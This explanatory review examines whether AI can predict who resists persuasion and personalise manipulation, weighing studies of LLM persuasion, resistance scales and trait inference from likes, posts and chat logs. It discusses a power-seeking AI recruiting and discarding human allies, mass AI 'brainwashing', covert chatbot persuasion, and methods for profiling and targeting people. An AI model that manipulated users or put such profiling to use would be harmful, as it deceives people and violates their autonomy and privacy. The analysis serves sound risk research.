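# Predicting resistance to persuasion and personalised manipulation by AI

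## The claim and the steps it depends on

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions by communicating with them. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write messages and hold conversations, have become good at it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, even when the human experts chose their issues, researched them beforehand and could win a £1,000 bonus. They were also nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

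A more ambitious claim is that an AI system could model each person, predict who will resist an attempt at influence, and tailor the attempt to overcome that resistance. This claim needs separate evidence, because a system can beat a champion debater on average by giving everyone the same good arguments.

### Persuasion, manipulation, resistance, susceptibility

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, so that they cannot weigh it properly. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes it from persuasion, which gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses that process. A single conversation can do both, as when a chatbot offers nine sound facts and one invented one. The designer's intent does not separate the two either. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023)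 defines AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not a designer wanted that. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, which Google had not intended.

Resistance is anything a person does, or is disposed to do, that reduces the effect of an attempt at influence. Raising objections is the most familiar kind. Susceptibility is how much a given attempt changes a given person. Resistance alone does not determine susceptibility, since someone may argue hard against a message and still change their view, or raise no objection and remain unpersuaded because the message was dull.

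*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed small matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise, with a partner who took the opposite side. The researchers told some participants that the partner was a person and others that it was an AI, although an LLM wrote the replies in both cases. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people regard an AI's position as fixed and see little point in trying to change it. If so, the same person's resistance varies with who they think they are talking to, which is a difficulty for any system that gives each person a single resistance score.

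### The five steps

The claim is a chain, and each step needs the one before it.

1. Resistance can be measured. Some questionnaire or record of behaviour must separate people who will hold out from people who will not.
2. It can be inferred from data. A system seldom gets to hand its targets a questionnaire, so it has to work from their posts, purchases or chats.
3. The individual response can be predicted. Knowing that somebody is stubborn is different from knowing what a particular message will do to them.
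4. Influence can be fitted to that prediction. Different people must respond best to different messages, and the system must find the right one for each.
5. People who hold out can be won over. Even the best available message might leave them where they were.

Losses at one step carry over to the next. Suppose 100 people would refuse a generic message, meaning one sent unchanged to everyone. In this invented example, a system correctly identifies 70 of them, finds a suitable approach for 35 of those, and persuades one in five of those 35, or seven people. A system that identified all 100 and did everything else equally well would persuade only ten, so impressive performance at a single step proves little about the overall result. Mistakes can also do harm, because a person the system misreads gets a message built for somebody else, which may work worse than the generic one.

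Persuasive AI could still do harm if one of these steps failed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports what Simon calls probably the largest public study of its kind. LLMs substantially changed the political attitudes of UK adults in the study, and Simon says that tailoring the answers to people's attitudes and demographics added little. The study is strong evidence that LLMs can persuade people, but rather weak evidence for steps three and four.

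Some persuaders don't need to win over the people who resist. The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power could back many human allies, drop the ones who make no progress and keep failing for years until a chance comes. Its opponent in the debate had replied that people adapt and that "society resists, pushes back." But such a plan may need only the people who are easily persuaded. The full chain of steps matters when the target is one particular person or nearly everybody.

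### Who makes the claim

The best-known recent version comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei cites "AI psychosis" and "AI girlfriends" as signs that current models can already have a powerful psychological influence on people. He thinks that much stronger models, if people used them every day and the models spent months or years learning how to sway each person, could probably achieve what he calls "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude." He says a ruler could use such models to secure loyalty under repression so severe that most populations would rebel. This is a very strong form of step five, since these people would have every reason to refuse.

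Amodei's claim is about "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and able to run as millions of copies. The essay's warnings come with a general caveat that nothing in them "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood." Amodei most fears a personal agent that gets to know someone over years and uses that knowledge to shape all of their opinions, so the effect of a single clever message is a poor test of the claim.

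Amodei is also pessimistic about defence. The essay argues that any ways to immunise people against propaganda will only be possible with comparably powerful AI, so everything depends on the balance of power between AI systems. It applies the same argument to drones and cyberattacks, where it is more convincing because one side's machines face the other's. A person who has heard a warning, or who does not open the app, has a defence that needs no computing power, though it may be a poor one against an assistant they rely on every day.

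Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar claim in October 2023, in a post quoted in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). He predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which set out how the company would track severe risks, listed persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (Zvi) quotes the old threshold for the highest level of persuasion risk, which was content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that runs against their interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*), saying that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. That is a decision about how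 to classify the risk, and it leaves open whether a model could ever convince almost anyone.

The earlier arguments are more guarded, and each depends on a different step. Kokotajlo (2020) labelled *Persuasion Tools* speculation and expected slow progress, improving defences, and some but not massive worsening of society's collective reasoning. The post expected progress because human persuaders never have enough time or records to learn which strategy works on a specific kind of person, while a system with data from millions of conversations with similar people might. This argument supports step three and assumes that what worked on similar people is a good guide to what will work on the next person.

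In *Risks from AI persuasion*, which draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, Barnes counts an AI as capable of "highly competent persuasion" if a person who knows it may be lying to them can talk to it for as long as they like and will still, with a probability of about one half, trust it above other sources for the next few days. One milder version is a companion bot that influences a person's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, and another is an assistant that a person relies on for advice and lets filter their news. Barnes gives a 15% chance that the strong version will be technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and a 30% chance for each of the milder ones, but calls these numbers "very made-up".

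Barnes also gave arguments against the claim. Human beings evolved among other people who were trying to manipulate them, so easy tricks should be rare. Deliberate research into extreme manipulation, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, achieved little. Only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, despite all the money campaigns spend. But most of this evidence concerns brief contact with strangers. Barnes thought a shortage of personal attention had limited persuasion, since friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, and an AI can supply unlimited conversation.

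Burtell and Woodside come closest to step four. They expect "personalized persuasion at scale", in which a system drafts many replies, picks the one most likely to persuade, never tires and draws on what it has learned from everybody else. They are less sure that people will trust a machine with no body and no first-hand experience, or privately conform to its opinions as they do to a group's. They offer weak evidence for the premise that persuasion works best when it is personal, citing a business survey in which 76% of customers were frustrated by recommendations that were not personalised and 78% said they were more likely to buy again from companies that personalise. The survey shows what customers say they like, but people can enjoy a tailored message without changing their minds.

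### Simon's objection

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI can persuade people but doubts that this ability will lead to much influence. In Simon's view, being persuasive is the "easy" part, getting someone's attention is hard, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Most of the experiments avoid the problem of getting attention because researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot. Simon also cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter with an LLM costs $48 to $75 when the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 by traditional methods, which makes the LLM cheaper but not drastically so.

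The researchers who run such experiments share part of this doubt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that persuasion was most effective in long discussions packed with information, and that nobody knows to what extent people would choose to have them outside a study. Tadepalli goes further, arguing that success in studies has not carried over to the real world, since campaigns and intelligence agencies have had the technology and there is no sign that it works. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays a more cautious finding from the International AI Safety Report, that there is little evidence so far that AI content manipulates people at scale. That finding is safer to accept than Tadepalli's claim, because a covert campaign that worked well would be hard to notice.

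Simon and Amodei's real disagreement is also about attention. Amodei's agent already has its user's attention, because the user has let it into their life. Some people do this willingly. Burtell and Woodside report that Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, reached 660 million users between 2014 and 2020 and averaged 23 conversational turns per session, against nine in text chats between people. But the time people spend talking to a chatbot doesn't necessarily change their views. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) found that a chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up moved them by about one percentage point over eight weeks, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 21.

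### How researchers measure an effect

Figures like these come from comparing two groups. Researchers randomly assign people to a persuasive conversation or to a control group that does not get one, then ask everyone the same question. Suppose average agreement with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 52 after the conversation and 44 in the control group. The treatment effect, the difference the conversation made compared with what would have happened without it, is 52 − 44 = 8 percentage points (pp). The control group is needed because opinions also change for other reasons. If both groups began at 43, the people who had the conversation rose by nine points on average, but they would have risen by one point without it.

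The average of "around 10 points" that Simon reports from the large UK study is a shift along an attitude scale, while Kalla's 21 points are a change in the share of people choosing one of two possible answers to a policy question. The figures therefore don't show that Kalla's conversation was twice as powerful.

An average effect of 8 pp also says nothing about who moved. Here are three invented groups of 100 people:

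| Group | What the conversation did | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone rose by 8 points | 8 pp |
| B | 20 people rose by 40 points and 80 did not move | 8 pp |
| C | 60 people rose by 20 points and 40 fell by 10 | 8 pp |

In group A, even the most stubborn person was partly persuaded. In group B, the 20 may all have been half convinced beforehand, and every real opponent may have been unmoved. In group C, the conversation moved 40 people in the wrong direction. The two averages, 52 and 44, don't show which of these cases occurred. No experiment can directly observe the effect on one individual, because the same person can't both have the conversation and go without it.

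In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had LLMs argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models substantially raised average belief when they argued for the theory and lowered it when they argued against it, but arguing against it produced more large changes. Because the participants were undecided, the experiment provides little evidence about committed believers or sceptics.

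### Slowed or overcome

Resistance slows influence when the effect is smaller, delayed or temporary. An attempt overcomes resistance when it produces a lasting change in people who would otherwise have refused. If the 8 pp effect in the example had shrunk to 2 pp a month later, the conversation would have had a real effect but overcome very little resistance. Burtell and Woodside cite a similar caution from the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues, who observed in 1953 that a person may appear persuaded without lastingly changing their behaviour.

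To show that an AI has overcome resistance, researchers have to identify people who are likely to refuse before the attempt, expose only some of them to it, and check much later whether those people still differ from the ones who were not exposed. A large average effect is not enough. Survey answers are weaker evidence than actions, since people sometimes state beliefs they do not act on.

Barnes points out, however, that an AI could keep someone's opinions changed for as long as they kept returning to it, even if each conversation had only a temporary effect. It would only need to persuade them to trust it over other sources and to come back before the effect wore off. A follow-up a month after a single chat would not detect this.

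## What resistance to persuasion is and how it is measured

To predict who will resist persuasion, a researcher must first define resistance, and psychologists use the word for several things. In a 2004 chapter on individual differences, Briñol, Tormala and colleagues describe it as an outcome (the message produces little or no change), a process (what the person does to fend it off), a motivation (the goal of staying unpersuaded) and a quality of an attitude or a person.

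The outcome is the easiest to record, because researchers only have to ask the same question before and after the message. But an unchanged answer doesn't show why the message failed. Valli and Nai (2022), in *Let Me Think about It*, point out that a persuader who knows how somebody resists can choose tactics that neutralise that form of resistance. For example, a charity's audited accounts might win over a person who distrusts the charity, but not one who has stopped reading.

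### Why people resist

Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat, often by rejecting the message. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a review by Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), reports that people can feel this threat even when they agree with the message or would benefit from following it. Forceful wording, such as "No other conclusion makes any sense", triggers reactance. Anger and counterarguing (producing objections to a message while receiving it) then tend to occur together, a pattern supported by a meta-analysis of 20 studies. Reactance can also cause a boomerang effect, in which people do more of what the message discouraged.

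People can also begin to resist when they notice a persuader's tactics. In the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994, people gradually develop theories about these tactics, for example that advertisers use puppies to stir the emotions. Recognising a tactic changes what the message means to them. Fransen and colleagues report that encountering one deceptive advertisement can make people sceptical of unrelated advertisements from other companies. Valli and Nai note that the model doesn't assume people always use this knowledge to resist. For example, someone may recognise the tactics in a car advertisement and still want the car.

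Albarracín and Karan (2022) report in *Resistance to Persuasion* that the most durable attitudes come to mind easily, are held with certainty, involve little ambivalence and rest on knowledge and careful thought. Certainty can change even when the attitude does not. In experiments that Tormala and Petty published in 2002, participants read a case for a new compulsory university exam and wrote objections to it. The researchers told some participants that the arguments were the strongest available and told others that the same arguments were weak. Neither group changed its attitude on average, but the people who thought they had resisted a strong case became more certain of their attitude and resisted a second message better.

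In a later experiment, Tormala and Petty gave students invented feedback on their objections. Students who were told their objections were weak kept their attitude but lost confidence in it. Their attitudes also correlated less strongly with what they intended to do (0.16, compared with 0.42 after favourable feedback), though the groups were so small that chance could explain the difference. In both experiments, a researcher who only compared students' attitudes to the exam before and after the message would have concluded that they resisted completely.

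### Four families of strategies

Fransen and colleagues group the ways people resist persuasion into four categories. For example, an office worker who drives to work might resist when their employer starts sending emails urging staff to cycle.

*Avoidance* means staying away from the message. The driver might delete the emails unread or take another corridor to avoid the campaign's organiser. *Contesting* means challenging the message. The driver can dispute its content (the route has no cycle lane), its source (the organiser owns a bicycle shop) or its tactics (the photograph of a wheezing child is meant to make people feel guilty).

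In *biased processing*, the driver reads the email but treats the information unevenly. They might decide that comfort matters more than fitness. They might accept that driving is bad for their health without letting that affect their overall opinion of it, or believe that they are safe because heart disease doesn't run in the family. In *empowerment*, the driver strengthens their own position without engaging with the email's arguments. They go over their reasons for driving (bolstering), remember that most of their colleagues drive too (social validation), or tell themselves that nothing will change their mind (self-assertion).

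Fransen and colleagues also proposed which motives lead to which strategies. They expected people who fear deception to contest the message, people who are reluctant to change to use biased processing and empowerment, and people who feel that their freedom is under threat to use both contesting and empowerment. Any of these motives can lead to avoidance if the person expects the message. A persuader could use these links to infer some motives from behaviour, but someone who contests a message may either fear deception or feel that their freedom is under threat, and those motives call for different responses. Fransen and colleagues knew of no study that had tested the links.

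### How much the strategies achieve

Valli and Nai asked 528 Americans to rate, on a scale from 0 to 10, their view of a voluntary quota under which parties would put forward women in at least 30% of contested congressional races. Each participant then read a senator's statement opposing their view, described their reactions to it, and answered the question again. About 46% gave the same answer as before, 38% moved towards the senator's position and 16% moved away from it.

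Only two of the eight strategies that Valli and Nai measured, counterarguing and suspicion of the senator's tactics, were associated with less persuasion. Anger, distrust of the senator and self-assertion made no clear difference. Valli and Nai then averaged all eight strategies into one index. They estimated that people at the bottom of the index would move 2.7 points towards the senator and people at the top would move 0.9 points away, and concluded that overall effort matters more than any single strategy.

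The study's figures make that conclusion doubtful, because few people are at either end of the index. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between people, goes with about half a point less persuasion for both the index and counterarguing alone. The model with eight separate strategies also explains more of the variation in opinion change (21%) than the model with the index (15%). The study also had no control group, and participants described their reactions only after reading the statement, so some may have noticed that they were unmoved and inferred that they must have argued back.

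### The questionnaires

To be useful for prediction, a questionnaire has to measure resistance before people see the persuasive message. Researchers usually begin by reporting its reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others. The conventional minimum is 0.70. A high alpha shows that answers to the items are related, but the scale may still fail to predict how people respond to a message.

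Hong's Psychological Reactance Scale has 11 items, such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me." *Reactance, Decisional Procrastination, and Hesitation* reports alphas of about 0.80 for the whole scale in two Australian studies, but only 0.48 to 0.63 for its four subscales in an American sample. A more recent survey, *Psychosocial Determinants of COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy*, reports 0.84 for the whole scale. The total score is therefore reasonably reliable, but the subscale scores, which would separate dislike of advice from dislike of rules, are not. None of these figures measures how far a high scorer's attitude will move. In theory, the trait should matter mainly when a message feels like pressure.

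Briñol and colleagues developed two scales that are closer to the subject. The Resistance to Persuasion Scale asks people how hard they think they are to persuade. The Bolster-Counterargue Scale asks how they resist, whether by rehearsing the reasons for their own view or by attacking the other side's reasons. Valli and Nai adapted two of its bolstering items for their own study (alpha = 0.71) and found that people who bolstered more were, if anything, slightly more persuaded.

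Both scales also assume that people can judge how persuadable they are. Albarracín and Karan describe a study in which people who felt confident they could defend their views on abortion and euthanasia were less inclined to stick to articles that agreed with them, and more likely to change their minds after reading. Someone who sincerely reports being hard to persuade may therefore be easier to persuade than someone who avoids opposing arguments.

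Kaptein's Susceptibility to Persuasion Scale is a questionnaire about which tactics work on a person. *The Susceptibility to Persuasion Strategies Among Arab Muslims* describes a version with 26 items on six tactics: reciprocity, commitment, liking, scarcity, consensus and authority. One item reads "I am very inclined to listen to authority figures". *Adaptive Persuasive Systems* (2012) reports a validation of the scale with 215 people and a two-week trial in which 73 people received text messages discouraging snacking. Messages that matched a person's scores reduced snacking more. Because the trial was small and short and measured a habit, it provides little evidence on whether the scale can predict a change of opinion.

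Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018), in *We will make you like our research*, built the much broader Susceptibility to Persuasion-II. Its 54 items cover ten traits, including self-control, sensation seeking, response to social influence and attitude to advertising. The alpha for the whole scale was about 0.94 in their first study and 0.82 among 6,609 people who volunteered through a BBC website. Among these volunteers, the total score explained only about 5% of the variation in how believable they had found ten common types of scam.

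A model of who had lost something to a scam did better, but mostly because it included whether they had replied to the scammers. People who have lost money may also describe their self-control differently afterwards. Modic and colleagues did not measure attitude change.

Need for cognition is the enjoyment of effortful thinking, measured with items such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." Valli and Nai's six-item version was reliable (0.87) but had no detectable relation to opinion change. A possible explanation is that people with a high need for cognition resist weak messages, as Albarracín and Karan report, but might well accept strong ones. If so, their scores would be more useful for choosing which arguments to use on them than for predicting whether they will resist.

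### Personality and opposing arguments

Broad personality traits are an attractive alternative, partly because a system might estimate them without a questionnaire. In *A Persuadable Type?* (2023), Nai, Schemeil and Valli gave 1,199 Americans short tests of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) and the "Dark Triad" (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism). They asked for opinions on free trade and on slowing the economy to counter climate change, showed each person an expert argument for the other side, and asked again. On each issue, about 43% moved towards the argument, and between a quarter and a third of those people changed sides.

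Nai and colleagues predicted how each of the eight traits would relate to persuasion, but only the prediction for conscientiousness held. Conscientious people found the opposing arguments more reasonable but shifted their opinions less, although the effect on opinions was weak and statistically significant only when both issues were pooled. Contrary to the predictions, agreeable people were less likely to change sides and narcissistic people were somewhat more persuaded. Openness and emotional stability had no detectable effect on persuasion.

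Extraverts rated the opposing arguments as less reasonable, but those whose opinions moved at all were more likely to change sides. A system that used hostile reactions to predict firm resistance would have been wrong about them. The analysis of persuasion also left out the 8 to 9% of people whose opinions moved away from the argument, although they showed the clearest resistance.

### Labelling resistance in conversations

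Researchers can also study what people write while someone tries to persuade them. Two projects have done this with PersuasionForGood, a collection of 1,017 online conversations in which one paid worker tried to persuade another to donate part of their earnings to Save the Children.

Tian (2022), in *Understanding User Resistance Strategies in Persuasive Conversations*, started from the typology of Fransen and colleagues. Two annotators labelled 447 resisting replies and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Tian merged the rarest labels into the others, which left avoidance, self-assertion, contesting the content and "weighting attributes", a form of biased processing. A neural network trained to tell these four apart was right 67% of the time. Its F1 score was 0.52 out of 1. F1 combines the share of replies given a label that belong there with the share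 of replies belonging to a label that the network finds.

With only 45 replies in the test set, the true accuracy could easily be 14 points higher or lower. The network's task was also easier than a real system's would be, because it was given only replies that the annotators had already recognised as resistance.

Dutt, Sinha and colleagues (2021) set a harder task in *ResPer*. They labelled every reply from the potential donor in 530 of the conversations with one of seven resistance strategies or none, and did the same for both sides in 800 simulated negotiations between buyers and sellers. Their network, which takes the earlier conversation into account, reached an average F1 across the categories of 0.56 on the donation conversations and 0.66 on the negotiations. About 82% of the potential donors' replies contained no strategy, and most of the network's errors came from labelling resisting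 replies as having none.

Annotators within each project largely agreed, but the two projects' results differ. Tian found no attacks on the source in the collection, while Dutt and colleagues found them in about 2% of replies. In one of Tian's examples, a person asks how donors can know that their money isn't buying another yacht for an executive. Tian labels this as weighting attributes, but it fits Dutt and colleagues' definition of doubting the organisation. Tian also counts "This is all I can afford" as self-assertion, though the person may simply be stating a fact. A persuader who chose tactics based on these labels would answer the same sentence differently depending on which scheme they used.

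People who resisted were less likely to donate. Tian reports donations in 54% of all the conversations, but in only 22% of the 166 that contained resistance and 16% of the 82 that contained self-assertion. Dutt and colleagues predicted whether people would donate from the sequence of strategies the potential donor used, with an F1 of 0.62. The persuader's strategies gave 0.59 and both together gave 0.65, while guessing would score about 0.5. Even this modest success is partly circular, because Dutt and colleagues define self-assertion in the donation conversations as an explicit refusal to donate.

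### Is there a resistant type of person?

Some evidence points to a general trait. *Individual Differences in Attitude Consistency Over Time* introduced an 11-item scale that asks people how stable their attitudes are. Scores changed little over five weeks and predicted how stable people's attitudes actually were on several topics. But an attitude that lasts in ordinary life might still change in response to a good argument, so stability is only a rough guide to resistance.

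Dogmatism seems a better candidate, since Albarracín and Karan report that dogmatic people generally resist persuasion more. But they also report that dogmatic people are more likely to listen without resisting when they regard the speaker as a favourable authority, and that authoritarian people are easily persuaded by high-status sources. A single score would class such people as resistant without showing which speakers could persuade them. The source also mattered for Tomaino's participants, who argued back less against a supposed AI.

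Depending on the topic, the more resistant group can become the less resistant one. Fransen and colleagues describe a study in which smokers paid more attention to a message that smoking is harmless than to one that called it a serious health risk, while non-smokers did the opposite. They also report that strongly committed supporters of Bill Clinton responded to the Lewinsky affair by giving less weight to honesty in a politician and more to intelligence and leadership. The supporters' resistance came from their commitment to one person and need not extend to anything else.

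Prior belief doesn't predict resistance in a simple way either. In Valli and Nai's study, people with more extreme opinions moved further towards the opposing argument, and so did people who thought the issue was important. The result for extreme opinions may be an artefact, because answers near the end of a scale have more room to move towards the middle and tend to drift that way anyway.

There is probably a weak general tendency to resist persuasion, but the topic, the source and the person's existing beliefs can easily outweigh it. The evidence for this is indirect. A proper test would send the same people many messages, on different topics and from different speakers, and measure how consistent each person's resistance is across them.

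Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring resistance to a particular message. *Development of a rating scale for measuring resistance to persuasive health messages* does this with six items, including "That is irrelevant to me" and "I want to protest against the message sender". But people can answer such questions only after seeing the message, which is too late for a system that has to predict their resistance beforehand.

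## Inferring a person's traits from their data

Few people would fill in a personality questionnaire for someone who wanted to change their mind. But most people leave traces of their behaviour online, such as likes, posts, searches and chats, and a model can use these to estimate their scores. Researchers have mostly tried this with the Big Five traits, which are only loosely related to resistance to persuasion.

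### From Facebook likes to trait scores

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) describes such a model, built from the data of 58,466 American volunteers. Most of them had taken a 20-item personality test and shared their Facebook Likes. The method has four steps.

1. Make a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 likes, such as bands, brands and films. A cell contains 1 if the person liked that thing and 0 if they didn't.
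2. Compress the table. A technique called singular-value decomposition finds likes that tend to occur together, so that 100 numbers can describe each person instead of 55,814.
3. Fit a formula that turns those numbers into a test score: estimated score = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀. The Cs are one person's 100 numbers. The α and βs are the same for everybody, and the computer chooses them to match the real scores as closely as possible.
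4. Apply the formula to people whose scores played no part in fitting it, and compare the estimates with their real scores.

Informative likes often have no obvious connection to the trait they predict. Liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, and fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page. People therefore can't keep a trait private just by avoiding pages that mention it.

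The estimates based on people's likes correlated with their measured scores at 0.43 for openness and 0.40 for extraversion, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlations were lower for the other three traits and much higher for age (0.75). Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. The personality test was itself imprecise. When people took it twice, their two openness scores correlated at only 0.50, so their likes were almost as informative about openness as a second test. For most other traits, the correlation between the estimates and the measured scores was about half the correlation between two tests.

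*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Wu Youyou and colleagues, 2015) compared a similar model with people's Facebook friends, using data from 86,220 volunteers. The model's estimates correlated at 0.56 with people's own answers, and their friends' ratings at 0.49. The University of Cambridge reported that the model needed 10 likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend and 300 to beat a spouse. Accuracy here means agreement with people's own answers, and a spouse may know someone's personality better than they do themselves. But the model also predicted outcomes such as substance use and political attitudes, some of them better than the person's own questionnaire did.

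### What LLMs can infer

Kosinski's method needs thousands of people who have supplied both their likes and their test scores, but an LLM can infer traits without them. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated 1,000 people on the Big Five after reading 200 of each person's Facebook updates, with no training for the task. The ratings correlated with the people's test scores at 0.29 on average, compared with 0.37 for an earlier model trained for the task. Most of the correlations came close to their maximum well before the 200th update, so more posts of the same kind would probably have added little.

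A chatbot can also ask questions to learn about a user's personality. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), 566 Americans each sent 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot and then took a 60-item personality test. The chatbot's inferences correlated with the test scores at 0.44 on average when it was told to find out about the user's personality, 0.22 when it was told to get to know the user, and 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary helpful assistant. The first condition was close to a disguised interview, because participants did not know the study's purpose. They found that chatbot about as pleasant as the one told to get to know them.

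Inferences from real interviews have sometimes been less accurate. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Coifman, 2025) reports on 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. No model's scores correlated above 0.27 with the interviewees' self-reported scores on a ten-item questionnaire. The questionnaire is a rough measure, which probably explains some of the mismatch.

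For an AI assistant, the most important data about users are their chat histories. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a small language model to sort the users into three groups on each personality trait. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the model was right up to 61% of the time. Guessing would be right a third of the time if the groups were equal in size. Accuracy improved with longer histories and also depended on the subject of the chat. Conversations about relationships and personal reflection gave a 44% improvement on the baseline for extraversion. Conscientiousness was the hardest trait to infer, which is a problem for a persuader because it was the only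 trait for which Nai and colleagues' prediction held in their experiment on opposing arguments.

Facts about people are often easier to infer than their personalities. Staab and colleagues showed that LLMs could infer personal attributes from public Reddit profiles with high accuracy. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people directly stated things like their age or gender, then asked an open-weight LLM to infer age, gender and country from the rest. The F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Among 212 Indian participants, the score for voting preference was only 0.52, but this was higher than the scores from the same people's search or YouTube histories.

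The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign that a person was a man, and fluent English as a sign that they were American. It classed 165 of the 360 women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A persuader using these profiles would therefore do worst with people who are unusual for their group, such as a female engineer in Lagos, and would have no warning that the profiles were wrong.

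Most of these studies used models well behind today's best, and Peters and colleagues regarded their results as a lower bound. Better models should infer more from revealing conversations, but a request to fix a spreadsheet may contain almost no evidence of extraversion. In November 2026, *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, which infers profiles from public chatbot logs, still warned against treating those profiles as reliable assessments of individual users.

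### Reading personality from a model's internal activity

An LLM processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability, for example that the person in a conversation is agreeable. Because the model computes the activations anyway, a probe can update its estimate after every message with almost no extra computation.

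In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on a small Llama model, using about 100 machine-written conversations for each category. They tested the probes on PersuasionForGood, the collection of charity conversations that Tian and Dutt had labelled. Compared with asking an LLM directly, the probes were slightly better at estimating extraversion but worse at estimating conscientiousness and agreeableness.

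Jaipersaud and colleagues also used the probes to identify people who would not be persuaded. They flagged anyone whose probability of being agreeable was below 0.2 or of being neurotic was above 0.8. Early in the conversation, at turns three to five, this rule caught a large share of the unpersuaded people with few false alarms. It still missed agreeable people who refused and wrongly flagged disagreeable people who donated. High agreeableness and low neuroticism did not identify the people who were persuaded.

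The probes may have been detecting refusals that people had already made. In one conversation, the neuroticism score peaked just as the person said they were unwilling to donate. In another, the agreeableness score fell sharply when the person asked a clarifying question. The flags also worked best around the point where people in these conversations usually reveal their decision. The collection had too few refusals, and an LLM wrote some of those added to make up the shortfall. The study is therefore better evidence that a system can detect resistance as it happens than that it can predict resistance from personality.

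### What errors cost

In an invented example, a campaign can afford to contact only a fifth of the population. Its message has an average effect of 8 percentage points, and the effect rises by 3 points for each standard deviation of some trait. If the trait follows a normal distribution, the top fifth of people average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. A campaign that knew everyone's true trait could contact just those people and get an average effect of 8 + 3 × 1.4 = 12.2 points.

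A campaign that selects people by an inferred score gains less than one with perfect knowledge of the trait, because some people with high scores don't have much of the trait. If the score correlates with the trait at r, people in the top fifth of scores average r × 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on the trait. When r is 0.4, that is 0.56 standard deviations, and the effect is 8 + 3 × 0.56 = 9.7 pp. This is 1.7 points more than choosing people at random, or 40% of the 4.2-point gain from perfect knowledge. The share equals r however many people the campaign selects, as long as the effect rises linearly with the trait and both the score and the trait are normally distributed.

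| Where the score comes from | r | Average effect in the chosen fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 8.0 pp |
| Chat with an ordinary assistant | 0.12 | 8.5 pp |
| Facebook posts read by an LLM | 0.29 | 9.2 pp |
| Chat with a chatbot assessing personality | 0.44 | 9.8 pp |
| Facebook likes, in Youyou's study | 0.56 | 10.4 pp |
| Perfect knowledge | 1 | 12.2 pp |

*Toward Psychoinformatics* points out that a correlation of 0.40 means that only 16% of the variation (0.40²) is shared. This figure measures how much of the difference between people the score explains, not how much a campaign gains by using it. A weak score can be useful to a campaign that contacts millions of people, but it is much less useful against one particular person. At r = 0.4, only about 38% of the people in the top fifth of scores would actually be in the top fifth for the trait.

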